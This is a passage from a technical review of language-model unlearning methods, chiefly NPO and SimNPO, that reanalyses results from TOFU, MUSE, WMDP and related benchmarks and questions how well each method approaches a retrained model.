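NPO scales each example's update by how far the answer's probability has fallen since unlearning began. Fan and colleagues argue that this is a poor measure of how much further the probability should fall. An answer that starts near the retrained model's probability needs only a small change, and a thoroughly memorised answer needs a large one, but the NPO loss keeps decreasing as either answer's probability falls further below its starting point. They call this *reference model bias*, and argue that it makes NPO's updates too strong on answers that are easy to forget and too weak on difficult ones. They looked for the bias by splitting TOFU's forget set by answer length, and then by how well the model had memorised the answers.

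### Short and long answers

On TOFU's 5% task, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half. Fan and colleagues conclude that NPO is ineffective at unlearning short answers.

The numbers are weak evidence for this. Forget quality is a p-value, and each half has only 100 questions. With that many questions, values of 0.58 and 0.81 correspond to largest gaps of about 0.11 and 0.09 between the truth-ratio distributions of the unlearned and retrained models. The two gaps differ by only about two questions in 100, and the difference between the models isn't statistically significant on either half. Forget quality also doesn't show whether NPO unlearned the short answers too little or too much.

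They expect a difference because, in work on preference optimisation, models tend to write long answers of lower quality. From this they infer that long answers are easier to unlearn. This reasoning fits TOFU badly, because GPT-4 wrote the answers and the original model then trained on all of them.

An appendix to the paper has a better argument. It follows the average log-probability per token, $a(t)$, of an answer with $L$ tokens. It sets the reference model's probability to 1 and assumes that $a$ changes linearly with the model's weights. Under NPO, this gives approximately

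$$a(t) = -\frac{1}{\beta L}\log\left(1 + 2\beta L^2 t\right)$$

Fan and colleagues conclude that the time needed to halve each token's probability is roughly proportional to $1/L$, so NPO unlearns long answers faster. But that holds only while $\beta L$ is small. Solving their equation for the halving time gives

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{2^{\beta L} - 1}{2\beta L^2}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a 20-token answer takes 45% as long to unlearn as a 5-token answer, and a 50-token answer takes 75% as long. A 100-token answer takes about six times as long as the 5-token one, because its adaptive weight fades before its tokens have lost much probability. By this reasoning, NPO is slow on very short and very long answers. The derivation does not include the reference model, so this length effect would exist even without reference model bias.

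### Memorised and unseen answers

For the second split, Fan and colleagues divided the 5% forget set in half and fine-tuned the original model on the retain set plus only one half. They then ran NPO and SimNPO on both halves together.

| | Before unlearning | After NPO | After SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, trained half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, unseen half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
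| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The paper describes the halves as strongly and weakly memorised, but the model never trained on the weakly memorised half. The experiment resembles a deletion request that includes documents the developer never used, which could easily happen when training records are poor. The unseen half already scored 0.01 before unlearning, so training on the other half must have changed how the model handled it. This may be because both halves contain questions about the same authors.

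NPO's failure on the trained half is much clearer than the length result, since with 100 questions a p-value that rounds to 0.00 requires a gap of about a quarter between the distributions. But strong memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because NPO's forget quality is 0.79 in the ordinary 5% task, where the model has trained on all 200 answers. The failure appears when the forget set contains both memorised and unseen answers.

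Fan and colleagues explain it through the adaptive weight, arguing that a memorised answer gets a small weight because the reference model gives it a high probability. But every answer starts with a weight of 1, however well the model has memorised it, and they themselves complain that most weights stay close to 1 during the first epoch.

The explanation can hold later in training. On the ordinary 5% task, the original model gives the forget-set answers an average probability of 0.99 per token, and the retrained model gives them 0.15. Once a 20-token answer has fallen from 0.99 to 0.15 per token, its weight with $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.045, while an unseen answer that began at 0.15 and has changed little still has a weight near 1.

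The early imbalance instead arises because the push on a token's logit is the weight times $1-p$. With every weight at 1, a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.15 gets 0.85. If all tokens in an answer were alike, NPO would begin by pushing about 85 times harder on the answers the model never saw. Gradient ascent has the same imbalance, so the reference model does not cause it, although a different weight could correct it.

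### How SimNPO allocates its updates

Simply deleting the reference model from NPO's weight would make the weight constant and turn the method back into gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed from SimPO, a version of DPO that needs no reference model and divides an answer's log-probability by its length. The SimNPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\gamma}s\right)\right], \qquad s = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}$$

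where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The margin $\gamma$ makes the forgetting requirement stricter, but raising it cost utility in their tests, and they normally set it to zero. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\frac{2s}{1+s}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The quantity $s$ is the answer's typical token probability raised to the power $\beta$. SimNPO's weight therefore depends on the answer's current probability, regardless of its probability before unlearning.

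Dividing by length evens out the total push on short and long answers. In the earlier example with 5-token and 50-token answers, NPO's total push on the long answer fell from ten times the push on the short one to less than a fifth of it. Under SimNPO with $\beta = 2.5$, both answers start with a total push of 1 if the model gives all their tokens a probability close to 1. The total push on each answer falls to 0.45 when each of its tokens has lost half a nat of log-probability, and to 0.15 when each has lost one nat. Each token of the short answer still gets ten times the weight of a token in the long one, which is why Fan and colleagues describe SimNPO as giving priority to short answers in the first two epochs.

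SimNPO's change of reference removes nearly all of the 85-fold difference between the pushes on memorised and unseen answers. With the same $\beta$ and the average probabilities above, the factor $2s/(1+s)$ is 0.99 for a memorised answer and 0.017 for an unseen one. Multiplying by $1-p$ gives pushes of about 0.010 and 0.015. This is a plausible reason for SimNPO's equal scores on the two halves.

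Fan and colleagues also tracked both methods by epoch and found that NPO lost more utility than SimNPO in the early epochs. They attribute the loss to NPO behaving like gradient ascent before its gradient weights fall. That may be right, but the runs also balanced the forget and retain losses differently. In the first update, SimNPO multiplies the gradient of a well-memorised 50-token answer by about 0.02, while NPO multiplies it by 1. Fan and colleagues searched values of $\lambda$, the multiplier on the retain loss, from 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO and from 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO. At the middle of each range, SimNPO's initial gradient on this answer is only 13% as strong as NPO's, relative to the retain loss, and this difference alone could protect utility.

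SimNPO's loss, like NPO's, is lowest when the forget-set answers have zero probability. Unlearning slows at a similar probability per token for all answers, and $\beta$ roughly determines that probability. The formula does not include the retrained model, so a developer would still have to find a suitable $\beta$ by experiment.

### Artificial sequences

Fan and colleagues repeated both comparisons on ten-state Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends only on the previous state. Sequences in the retain set mostly move among states 1 to 3, one group of forget-set sequences among states 4 to 6, and the other among states 7 to 9. At each step a sequence has a 20% chance of leaving its three states, and state 10 belongs to no group. The researchers generated 10,000 retain sequences and 5,000 for each forget group, trained a four-layer GPT-2 model on most of them, and then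 ran 50 steps of unlearning.

They scored the model by the KL divergence between its predictions and the true transition probabilities, which measures how far the one distribution is from the other. A successful method increases the divergence on the forget sequences and keeps it low on the retain sequences. For comparison, they trained a model without the forget sequences.

In one experiment, the sequences in the last forget group had 5 states and all the others had 20. The retrained model's divergence on the short sequences was 0.44. NPO damaged the model's predictions on the retain set more than SimNPO did in reaching that value. In the other experiment, every sequence had 20 states, but the experimenters left the last forget group out of pretraining. NPO produced a larger difference between the trained and unseen groups than SimNPO did for the same damage to the retain set.

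These experiments are more convincing than the length split on TOFU because the experimenters control what the model has seen and know the correct probabilities. But they don't isolate the effect of the reference model, because Fan and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each method. When every sequence has 20 states, SimNPO's $\beta$ of 4 is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.2 in an NPO formula with the reference probability set to 1. NPO's own $\beta$ was 1.0, so its weight faded after a fifth of the fall in log-probability that SimNPO's required. This difference could explain some of NPO's uneven forgetting.

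### Relearning from the shortest answers

If NPO leaves short answers partly intact, a little training on them should restore more of the forget set than training on other answers. Fan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the unlearned models for three epochs on 40 answers, which is 20% of the 5% forget set. They used the shortest answers in one version and a random selection in the other, and repeated the random selection five times.

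NPO's forget quality fell more after training on the shortest answers than after training on the same number of random ones, even though the shortest answers contain fewer tokens. SimNPO's fell more slowly in both cases, and SimNPO showed no comparable weakness to the short answers. NPO's larger drop after training on the short answers is better evidence than the length split that it unlearns them too little, since unlearning them too much would not obviously make them easier to restore.

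A retrained model would also learn something from those 40 answers, and the experiment did not measure how much. The shortest answers may also differ in kind from the longer ones, since *Unlearning That Lasts* points out that many TOFU questions need only a yes or a no. Relearning such an answer may shift a model's behaviour on other yes-or-no questions without restoring any facts about the authors.

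### SimNPO on real facts

SimNPO's advantage did not carry over to the tests in *Unlearning That Lasts*. That paper introduced Less Prominent Facts (LPF), a set of 100 questions whose answers the model should forget. The questions cover five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials, and the answers are dates, names and places that a language model has already learned in pretraining. The experimenters counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every rephrasing of the question. They also had an AI judge compare the unlearned model's answers to ordinary requests with the original model's. A win rate of 0.5 means the judge found them equally good.

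| Model and test | NPO: facts remaining | SimNPO: facts remaining | NPO: win rate | SimNPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B on LPF | 6% | 32% | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Phi-3 Mini on LPF | 1% | 45% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3 Mini on RWKU | 50% | 43% | 0.48 | 0.47 |

On LPF, SimNPO caused less forgetting than NPO and more damage to the model, whose answers became very repetitive. In a longer run on the Llama model, raising SimNPO's learning rate cut the share of facts remaining from 29% to 8%, but also cut the win rate from 0.12 to 0.01. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, the two methods had almost the same win rate, and SimNPO caused slightly more forgetting on the question-and-answer test in the table.

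*Unlearning That Lasts* attributes the damage to the missing reference model, because SimNPO's forget loss has "no term to control the deviation from the base model". This explanation is incomplete. The reference model in NPO slows updates on the forget-set answers, but nothing in NPO's forget loss keeps other answers from changing, and both methods had a retain loss. The missing reference model also doesn't explain why the same Phi-3 model did well on RWKU.

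Answer length may be the reason. LPF answers are a few tokens long, so dividing by length hardly weakens SimNPO's updates, while RWKU's forget set consists of whole paragraphs. However, the runs also used different learning rates and loss weights, and nobody has tested this explanation directly. SimNPO's result on LPF is poor for a method meant to improve the unlearning of short answers. LPF has no retrained model for comparison, so its results can't show which method came closer to retraining.

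### Other choices of reference model

Using a model retrained without the forget set as the reference would not make NPO stop at that model's probabilities. *SIEVE* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, describes NPO with a reference trained only on the retain set. This differs from the original method and would require the model that approximate unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. The one-word answer discussed earlier had a probability of 0.6 before unlearning and 0.06 in the retrained model. With *SIEVE*'s $\beta$ of 0.4 and the retrained model as reference, the adaptive weight starts at 1.43 and is exactly 1 when the probabilities match. With the original model as reference, it would be 0.57 at that point. The retrained reference therefore makes NPO push harder past the correct value, because the loss still rewards lower probabilities. The reference would be a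 target only if the loss were lowest when the two models agreed.

*CiPO* (2026), which unlearns facts from models that write out their reasoning, drops the reference model for a different reason. It uses SimPO's length-normalised loss to avoid tying updates to a model that may still contain the association being unlearned.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, object that a fixed reference becomes less informative as the model moves away from it, and that it produces weak penalties where the original model was most confident. They replace it with one minus the model's current probability, computed separately for each token. If a token has probability $p$, its weight, before averaging over the answer, is

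$$w(p) = \frac{\beta\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 2$, a token with probability 0.99 has a weight of 2, a token with probability 0.5 has a weight of 1 and a token with probability 0.15 has a weight of 0.06. Training therefore updates the model strongly on tokens it still predicts confidently and very weakly on tokens it has mostly stopped predicting.

In a case study on Harry Potter text, this method reduced the probability of "Snape" by 90%, while NPO reduced it by less than 1%. It reduced the probability of "the" by 16%, while NPO reduced it by 38%. There were exceptions, such as the first token of "Azkaban", whose probability fell by 51% with NPO and only 16% with this method. More precise targeting did not reliably bring the model close to a retrained one. On TOFU with the small Phi-1.5 model, forget quality was above 0.05 on the 1% task but below it on the 5%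 and 10% tasks.

### Separating length from the reference model

SimNPO both removes the reference model and divides by answer length, so its better scores do not show which change matters. An ablation by Fan and colleagues tests length division alone. As SimNPO's $\beta$ goes to zero, its adaptive weight disappears, leaving gradient ascent with a retain loss and with each example's gradient divided by the answer's length, $|y|$. On TOFU's 5% task, this had much better forget quality than the same method without the division, though SimNPO did better still. Dividing by length therefore helps even without a reference model or an adaptive weight.

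The probabilities on TOFU suggest that length also matters more than the reference model when the adaptive weight is present. The original model gives forget-set answers an average probability of 0.99 per token, so a whole 50-token answer has a probability of about 0.6. Raising this to the power of 0.1, as NPO does with $\beta = 0.1$, gives 0.95. If the reference probability were 1, the initial adaptive weight would change only from 1 to 0.975. Removing the reference should therefore have little effect on most answers in the ordinary TOFU task. SimNPO's forget quality of 0.99 on that task, against 0.79 for NPO, more likely reflects length division, the different $\beta$ or tuning. The reference can have a large effect when a forget set contains both memorised and unseen answers, because their starting probabilities are very different.

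The ablation lacks a version of NPO that keeps its reference but divides by length. Yang and colleagues tested something close to it. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 132 question-and-answer pairs about Harry Potter and measured its remaining knowledge of the books. Their method cut the score from 40.0 to 0.7. When they restored the original model as the reference but still averaged over tokens, the score fell only to 21.2. General knowledge hardly changed. Both versions divide by length, so this is fairly direct evidence that the choice of reference matters separately from length normalisation.

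The remaining variant used one weight for the whole answer instead of separate token weights, again adjusted for length, and scored 35.0. The probability of a whole answer is usually tiny, so one minus that probability is almost 1 and the variant is nearly the same as SimNPO. This variant forgot less than the one with the old reference and separate token weights, so on this task weighting tokens individually mattered at least as much as replacing the reference.

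These scores measure how much the model forgot, but there was no retrained model for judging how much it should have forgotten. They may also depend heavily on tuning. In another set of runs on the same questions, NPO scored 14.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 41.4 with $\beta = 0.2$, while the model scored 40.6 before unlearning. The two studies show that answer length and the reference model can each have an effect, but neither compares all four combinations with a retrained model, so it is still unknown which matters more for getting close to retraining.

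### Weighting by token and by influence

Dividing by length makes long and short answers contribute more equally to the gradient, but the tokens within an answer can still contribute unequally. Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, found that the first few tokens dominated SimNPO's gradient. They were training models to stop agreeing with users for the sake of approval, and many of the unwanted answers began with a phrase such as "You are absolutely right!" SimNPO could lower the probability of the whole answer by suppressing this opening and leaving the rest nearly intact.

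Their remedy gives the first token a weight of 0.05, the next 14 tokens a weight of 0.1 and all later tokens a weight of 1. With equal weights, the method would be SimNPO. On questions about philosophy, which they kept out of training, Llama-3-8B agreed with the user 95% of the time before unlearning, 64% after NPO, 43.6% after SimNPO and 43.2% after the new method. The position weights thus added little to SimNPO. The improvement from NPO to SimNPO is larger, but agreeing with the user is a general behaviour, so there is no specific set of training examples to delete and therefore no retrained model to compare with.

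Fixed positions only roughly indicate which tokens carry the unwanted information. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) trains a separate scorer to estimate each token's importance. It keeps SimNPO's average over the answer but gives high-scoring tokens more weight and structural words less. This addresses a weakness of both NPO and SimNPO, which use a single weight for the whole answer.

Another approach replaces probability with an estimate of each example's contribution to the model. In *IMU*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) criticise NPO for scaling its updates by the model's confidence in an answer, which may not match the example's effect on the model's parameters. They use influence functions, which estimate how the model would change if one example were missing from training. The examples whose removal would most raise the loss on the forget set get the strongest gradient-ascent updates,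 while those whose removal would lower it get none.

Computing influence for every parameter takes too much computation, so the method uses only the model's final layer and estimates the curvature of the loss from the forget set alone. The paper acknowledges earlier findings that influence estimates for deep networks are often unreliable. In tests on images and text, the method achieved as much forgetting as uniform gradient ascent and preserved 30% more utility on average. In principle, influence is closer than confidence to the definition of unlearning, since it estimates the effect of leaving an example out. But the method uses the estimate only to set the strength of each update, so a developer still has to decide when to stop.

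## Tests of what models say after NPO

The most direct test of a model after NPO is to ask it questions and read the answers. Researchers who do this report that some models still give the fact they were meant to forget, in other words or in another format, while others can no longer write a sensible sentence. The answers are hard to judge because a retrained model also gets some questions right, and its wrong answers are usually fluent.

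### Four answers to one question

Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's invented authors, writes in English to reach a global audience. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models which language she typically writes in, before and after unlearning 10% of the invented authors. The original model answered correctly, in almost the same words as the training data. After NPO, a Llama-3.2-1B model still gave the correct answer, but paraphrased it as "She mainly writes in English." After gradient ascent, a model answered a question about another author by repeating "always" until it ran out of space. A model unlearned with one of Li and colleagues' own methods gave the plausible but wrong answer that Hsiao's works are mostly in "the Taiwanese dialect".

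A retrained model has never seen anything about Hsiao, so it would most likely give a fluent guess. It might guess Chinese or Taiwanese from her name, or English because the question is in English. It would be very unlikely to reproduce the training sentence and would not repeat one word endlessly. The plausible wrong answer is therefore the closest of the four to what retraining would produce. But the paraphrase alone doesn't prove that NPO failed, since some retrained models might guess English too.

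Li and colleagues give several more examples of NPO's failures, some more convincing than others. One answer connects an author's work to Taipei and another to Baghdad, but the questions name those cities. A third places Rajeev Majumdar's novels in India, which a model could guess from his name. In the most convincing example, the model was asked about a book by Xin Lee Williams with a theme similar to "The Town That Drowned". It answered "The Village That Vanished", the exact title in the training data, which a retrained model could hardly guess.

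### Why paraphrases survive

Probability taken from a token tends to go to the most likely alternatives, and the same can happen with whole sentences. Li and colleagues call this the *squeezing effect*. Suppose the original model gives the training sentence about Hsiao a probability of 0.90, other sentences that name English a total of 0.08, and sentences that name another language a total of 0.02. Unlearning then cuts the training sentence's probability to 0.05. If the freed probability goes to the other sentences in proportion to what they already had, the other sentences naming English rise to 0.76 and those naming another language to 0.19. The training sentence is now 18 times less likely, but the chance that the model answers "English" has fallen only from 98% to 81%.

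This arithmetic may not hold in a real model, because all the sentences depend on the same weights. Making "English" less likely in one sentence could also make it less likely in the others. Li and colleagues therefore generated a range of answers from the original model and sorted them by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. An AI judge rated the most probable answers closest in meaning to the training answer. They then tracked the probabilities during unlearning. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most probable alternatives at first became more likely as the training answers became less likely. Gradient ascent later made the alternatives unlikely too, as the model collapsed. Under NPO they stayed likely, perhaps because the adaptive weight had already faded.

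Unlike most output tests, this one included a retrained model. The judge rated NPO's answers considerably closer to the forgotten ones than the retrained model's answers were, and only slightly less close than the original model's most probable alternatives. However, NPO nearly matched retraining on a forgetting score that Li and colleagues built from four of the benchmark's automatic measures, including the probability of a paraphrased answer. On the 10% task, NPO scored 0.58, 0.58 and 0.57 on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the retrained models scored 0.58, 0.57 and 0.57.

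The judge's ratings call for some caution because its instructions define a rating of 5 as both "success" at unlearning and "identical meaning", which contradict each other. The paper treats higher similarity as a fault when it compares NPO with retraining, but as an improvement when it presents its own methods. The "Village That Vanished" answer is good evidence that a fact survived, whatever the judge's scale means, but a single answer doesn't show how common such cases are.

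### Suppressing the alternatives as well

Li and colleagues' remedy is to push down the answers that the model would otherwise turn to. The version called BS-T works on tokens. At each position in a forget-set answer, let $e$ be a distribution with all its weight on the training token, and let $q$ be the model's current distribution over its $k$ most probable tokens. BS-T mixes the two and lowers the log-probability of each token $v$ according to its share of the mixture:

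$$t = (1-\mu)\,e + \mu\,q, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-T}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\sum_i \sum_v t_{i,v}\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before position $i$. With $\mu = 0$ this is gradient ascent. Li and colleagues tried values of $\mu$ from 0.1 to 0.6 and of $k$ from 5 to 50.

The formula counters squeezing less than it seems to. Let $M$ be the total probability of the top $k$ tokens. One step of size $\eta$ on the logits changes the logit of an alternative in the top $k$ by $\eta\,\pi_v(1 - \mu/M)$, where $\pi_v$ is its current probability. When the model is confident, $M$ is close to 1, so the alternative's logit still rises, by $1-\mu$ times as much as under gradient ascent. The push on the training token shrinks by the same factor, so BS-T behaves like gradient ascent with a smaller step. It lowers the alternatives' logits only when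 $\mu$ exceeds $M$, which requires the model's predictions to be spread over many tokens, or when the developer flattens $q$ first, an option Li and colleagues mention.

The other version, BS-S, works on whole sentences. It samples up to five answers per question from the model and adds them to the forget set, so it targets the paraphrases directly. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both versions steadily lowered the probabilities of the training answers and of the most probable alternatives.

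Suppressing everything the model is likely to say can also remove answers that a retrained model would give. On MUSE's Harry Potter task, both versions cut the scores for verbatim and knowledge memorisation to zero, while the retrained model scored 14 and 30 out of 100. Asked about Hsiao's language, the BS-S model avoided "English" but ended its answer with "translation agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language".

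### Is a surviving paraphrase a failure?

Triantafillou and colleagues use the squeezing result as an example of confusing untraining with unlearning. They ask, without answering, whether surviving paraphrases are "really a failure mode of NPO". If the aim is to undo training on one sentence, the model may still state the fact in other words whenever a retrained model would. The paraphrase is a fault only if the aim is to remove the fact itself. In their view, suppressing the model's likely alternatives effectively turns an untraining method into an unlearning one.

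The reply is right for a fact that also appears in the retain set. It is less convincing for TOFU, where the forget set contains everything the model learned about each forgotten author, so the two aims coincide. If models unlearned with NPO state these facts more often than retrained models do, they have unlearned too little by either standard.

### The same fact in other formats

A model can also lose a fact in one type of question and keep it in another. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) trained models with NPO on ordinary text about 200 famous people. They measured the probability of the correct answer in four formats: a direct question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question, and a question that the model must answer one character at a time. The changes below are relative to each model before unlearning.

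| Format | Llama-3-8B, people to forget | Llama-3-8B, people to retain | Mistral-7B, people to forget | Mistral-7B, people to retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −47% | −6% | −53% | −27% |
| Fill in the blank | −53% | −21% | −55% | −32% |
| Multiple choice | −20% | −7% | −4% | −1% |
| Spelled out | −17% | −5% | −80% | −72% |

Ye and colleagues attribute the weak effect on multiple choice to the tokens involved. Training on text about King lowers the probability of "1947" as his year of birth. In a multiple-choice question the answer is a letter such as "A", and training on the forget set doesn't make that letter less likely. Spelling an answer out also replaces its usual tokens with smaller ones. The 80% fall on Mistral came mostly from damage to the model's ability to spell out answers at all, since performance on spelled-out answers about people it should have retained fell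 almost as much.

Some of the difference between formats may not come from unlearning. Recognising the right year in a list is easier than recalling it, and a model that knows nothing still gives the correct letter some probability. The percentages are therefore not quite comparable, but these effects don't easily explain a fall of only 4% on Mistral.

The experiment did not include a retrained model for comparison. A model retrained without a few passages about Stephen King could still state when he was born, so if the goal is to delete specific data, NPO's large effect on direct questions could be over-unlearning. The experiment is a better test of removing all information about a person from a model, and by that standard the multiple-choice results are poor.

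Ye and colleagues propose changing how the model represents the person, for example by editing one layer so that it treats Stephen King as Donald Trump. On Llama-3-8B, this cut the probability of correct answers by 71% for direct questions but only 25% for multiple-choice questions. It did less damage than NPO to answers about other people in all four formats. However, a retrained model would not confuse King with Trump.

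### Scientific claims and political narratives

Two studies from the summer of 2026 applied the same idea to larger units of knowledge. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used claims from papers in computer science and medicine, and from papers that journals later retracted. The researchers wrote several questions about each claim and divided them into two sets. If unlearning one set removes the claim itself, the model should also lose the answers to the other set. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after NPO with a retain loss, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

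| Model and claims | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, computer science | 94 → 82 | 89 → 90 | 59 → 58 |
| OLMo-3-7B, medicine | 79 → 67 | 66 → 68 | 59 → 60 |
| OLMo-3-7B, retracted papers | 88 → 63 | 85 → 75 | 59 → 55 |
| Llama-3-8B, computer science | 94 → 70 | 78 → 86 | 65 → 63 |
| Llama-3-8B, medicine | 72 → 27 | 56 → 15 | 65 → 47 |
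| Llama-3-8B, retracted papers | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 65 → 51 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting is largely limited to the questions used for unlearning. This fits the computer science results and OLMo's medical results. On Llama's medical and retracted claims, however, scores on the other questions fell about as much as scores on the ones used for unlearning, or more. MMLU also fell by 14 to 18 points in those cases, so the model may have lost a general ability to answer questions along with the claims. Its scores on other questions about the same medical papers rose from 83% to 94%, but the retain loss can draw on those questions. If it did, the high score shows little about untrained material.

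The study did not include a retrained model, and it is unclear how one would score. Later papers often repeat a claim, so a retrained model could still learn it from them. It could also guess some answers correctly, because some of the questions are true-or-false or multiple-choice.

Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tried to remove whole narratives, such as the account in which NATO's expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine. They tested four unlearning methods, including NPO, on four models of about 12 billion parameters in up to four languages. The forget set was the models' own answers endorsing the narrative. They then tested the models with increasingly indirect questions. They first asked for an explanation of the narrative, next attributed it to commentators, and then asked for a comparison with a rival account. The most abstract questions described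 an alliance A that expands near B, after which B attacks C.

The models generally kept the narrative early in training and produced broken or repetitive text late in training. The useful versions came from the middle of the run. To find them, Makovska and Fletcher score each saved version by $s(1-g)^2$, where $s$ is the fraction by which endorsements have fallen and $g$ is the share of broken answers. A version that removes 60% of endorsements and breaks 10% of answers scores 0.49, while one that removes 90% of endorsements but breaks half of the answers scores 0.23.

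The selected versions of the models endorsed the narratives less often, and this effect could extend to questions unlike those used for unlearning. Some models still connected the abstract story to NATO, Russia and Ukraine, but a model could learn that connection from ordinary news coverage, and making it isn't an endorsement. The researchers deliberately made no assumption about which training data had taught the models the narrative, so there is no forget set in the usual sense and no retrained model for the unlearned models to match.

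### Penalising harmless words

Most words in a forget-set answer reveal nothing private. In the sentence about Hsiao, only "English" reveals the fact, but NPO also lowers the probability of "typically writes her books in", a phrase that would suit many authors the model should remember. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of NPO's damage to this. In its experiments, running NPO for ten epochs on TOFU's 5% task reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11.

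The researchers then had ChatGPT mark the words that carried unwanted information and applied NPO only to those words. Utility still fell by 74%, and the model became worse at predicting the harmless words even though the loss no longer penalised them. This is presumably because the harmless words depend on many of the same weights as the marked ones.

Zhou and colleagues made two further changes. One is a *preservation loss*, which trains the model on the harmless words so that it keeps predicting them. The other replaces NPO's probability ratio with a difference in logits. NPO can make "English" less probable either by lowering its logit or by raising those of other words, and raising the others may disturb unrelated text. The new loss directly rewards a lower logit for each unwanted token:

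$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPL}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\hat{y}|}\left(z_i^{\text{ref}} - z_i^{\theta}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ contains the unwanted tokens, $z_i^{\theta}$ and $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ are the logits that the current and reference models give to the $i$-th unwanted token, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. With both changes, the model kept most of its utility, and its forget quality was comparable to NPO's.

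Neither change is designed to match the retrained model. The new loss can fall without any forgetting if the model lowers all its logits by the same amount, because that leaves every probability unchanged. The preservation loss is a stranger choice for a deletion request, because it further trains the model on most of the words it has to forget. A retrained model would have no special familiarity with the wording of those sentences. The probability of "typically" should therefore fall somewhat, since a model that had never seen the sentence might well have predicted "mainly".

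The fall to 0.11 also depends on how the experimenters ran NPO. Li and colleagues added a retain loss and searched over its strength and NPO's $\beta$. On the same 5% task, their NPO models had utility scores between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 before unlearning. Their score also includes a measure of fluency, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

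### Loss of general ability

The worst damage appears in tests on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for making biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested models after unlearning the biological part. They ran MMLU, counted correct answers to open questions about the world, and measured how often the models followed instructions.

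| Model | MMLU | Correct open answers | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 58.5 | 1,591 | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 43.7 | 53 | 0% |
| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | 49.5 | 1,332 | 95.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 63.8 | 1,720 | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 50.6 | 519 | 76.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 55.8 | 39 | 0.8% |

On Zephyr, NPO left a model that could hardly answer an open-ended question, while SimNPO kept most of the original's abilities. On Llama-3-8B the order reversed, and the SimNPO model stopped following instructions. (The paper's table names this model as Llama-3-8B, but its text says Qwen3-8B.) The Zephyr result therefore doesn't support a general ranking of the two methods. Gu and colleagues downloaded both Zephyr models ready-made from a public repository and did not tune them for a fair comparison.

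The loss on MMLU is better established. Li and colleagues ran NPO on Zephyr and WMDP themselves, tuning its settings, and MMLU fell from 58 to 44. SimNPO also ended at 44 in their experiment. Random guessing scores 25, so NPO removed about 40% of the model's score above chance. A model retrained without the biology texts might lose a few points on related subjects, but it would still follow instructions.

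MMLU can also understate the damage. Experimenters commonly score such tests by checking which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, so a model can do fairly well without being able to write a sentence. Three other Zephyr models in the study, all unlearned by forms of gradient ascent or NPO, also got exactly 53 open questions right. This coincidence suggests that the 53 correct answers reflect how the scoring handles broken text rather than any remaining knowledge.

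A damaged model may choose "I don't know" because of where the option appears, which can look like an admission of forgetting. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the WMDP questions. On Llama-3-8B, the NPO model chose it 71.0% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the original model. When they replaced the option with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, the NPO model chose that sentence 71.1% of the time, so it was avoiding the first four options regardless of the fifth option's content. When they moved the extra option to random positions in tests on Zephyr, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among five options.

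Gu and colleagues want an unlearned model to admit ignorance consistently, and they count an invented answer as dishonest. Retraining doesn't guarantee this behaviour, since a retrained model may also invent an answer.

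## Benchmark comparisons with a retrained model

### NPO on TOFU in 2024

When Zhang and colleagues introduced NPO in 2024, they tested it on TOFU and counted a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. On the 1% task, some older methods also passed that threshold. On the 5% task, only versions of NPO did, and on the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss passed it while keeping most of the model's utility.

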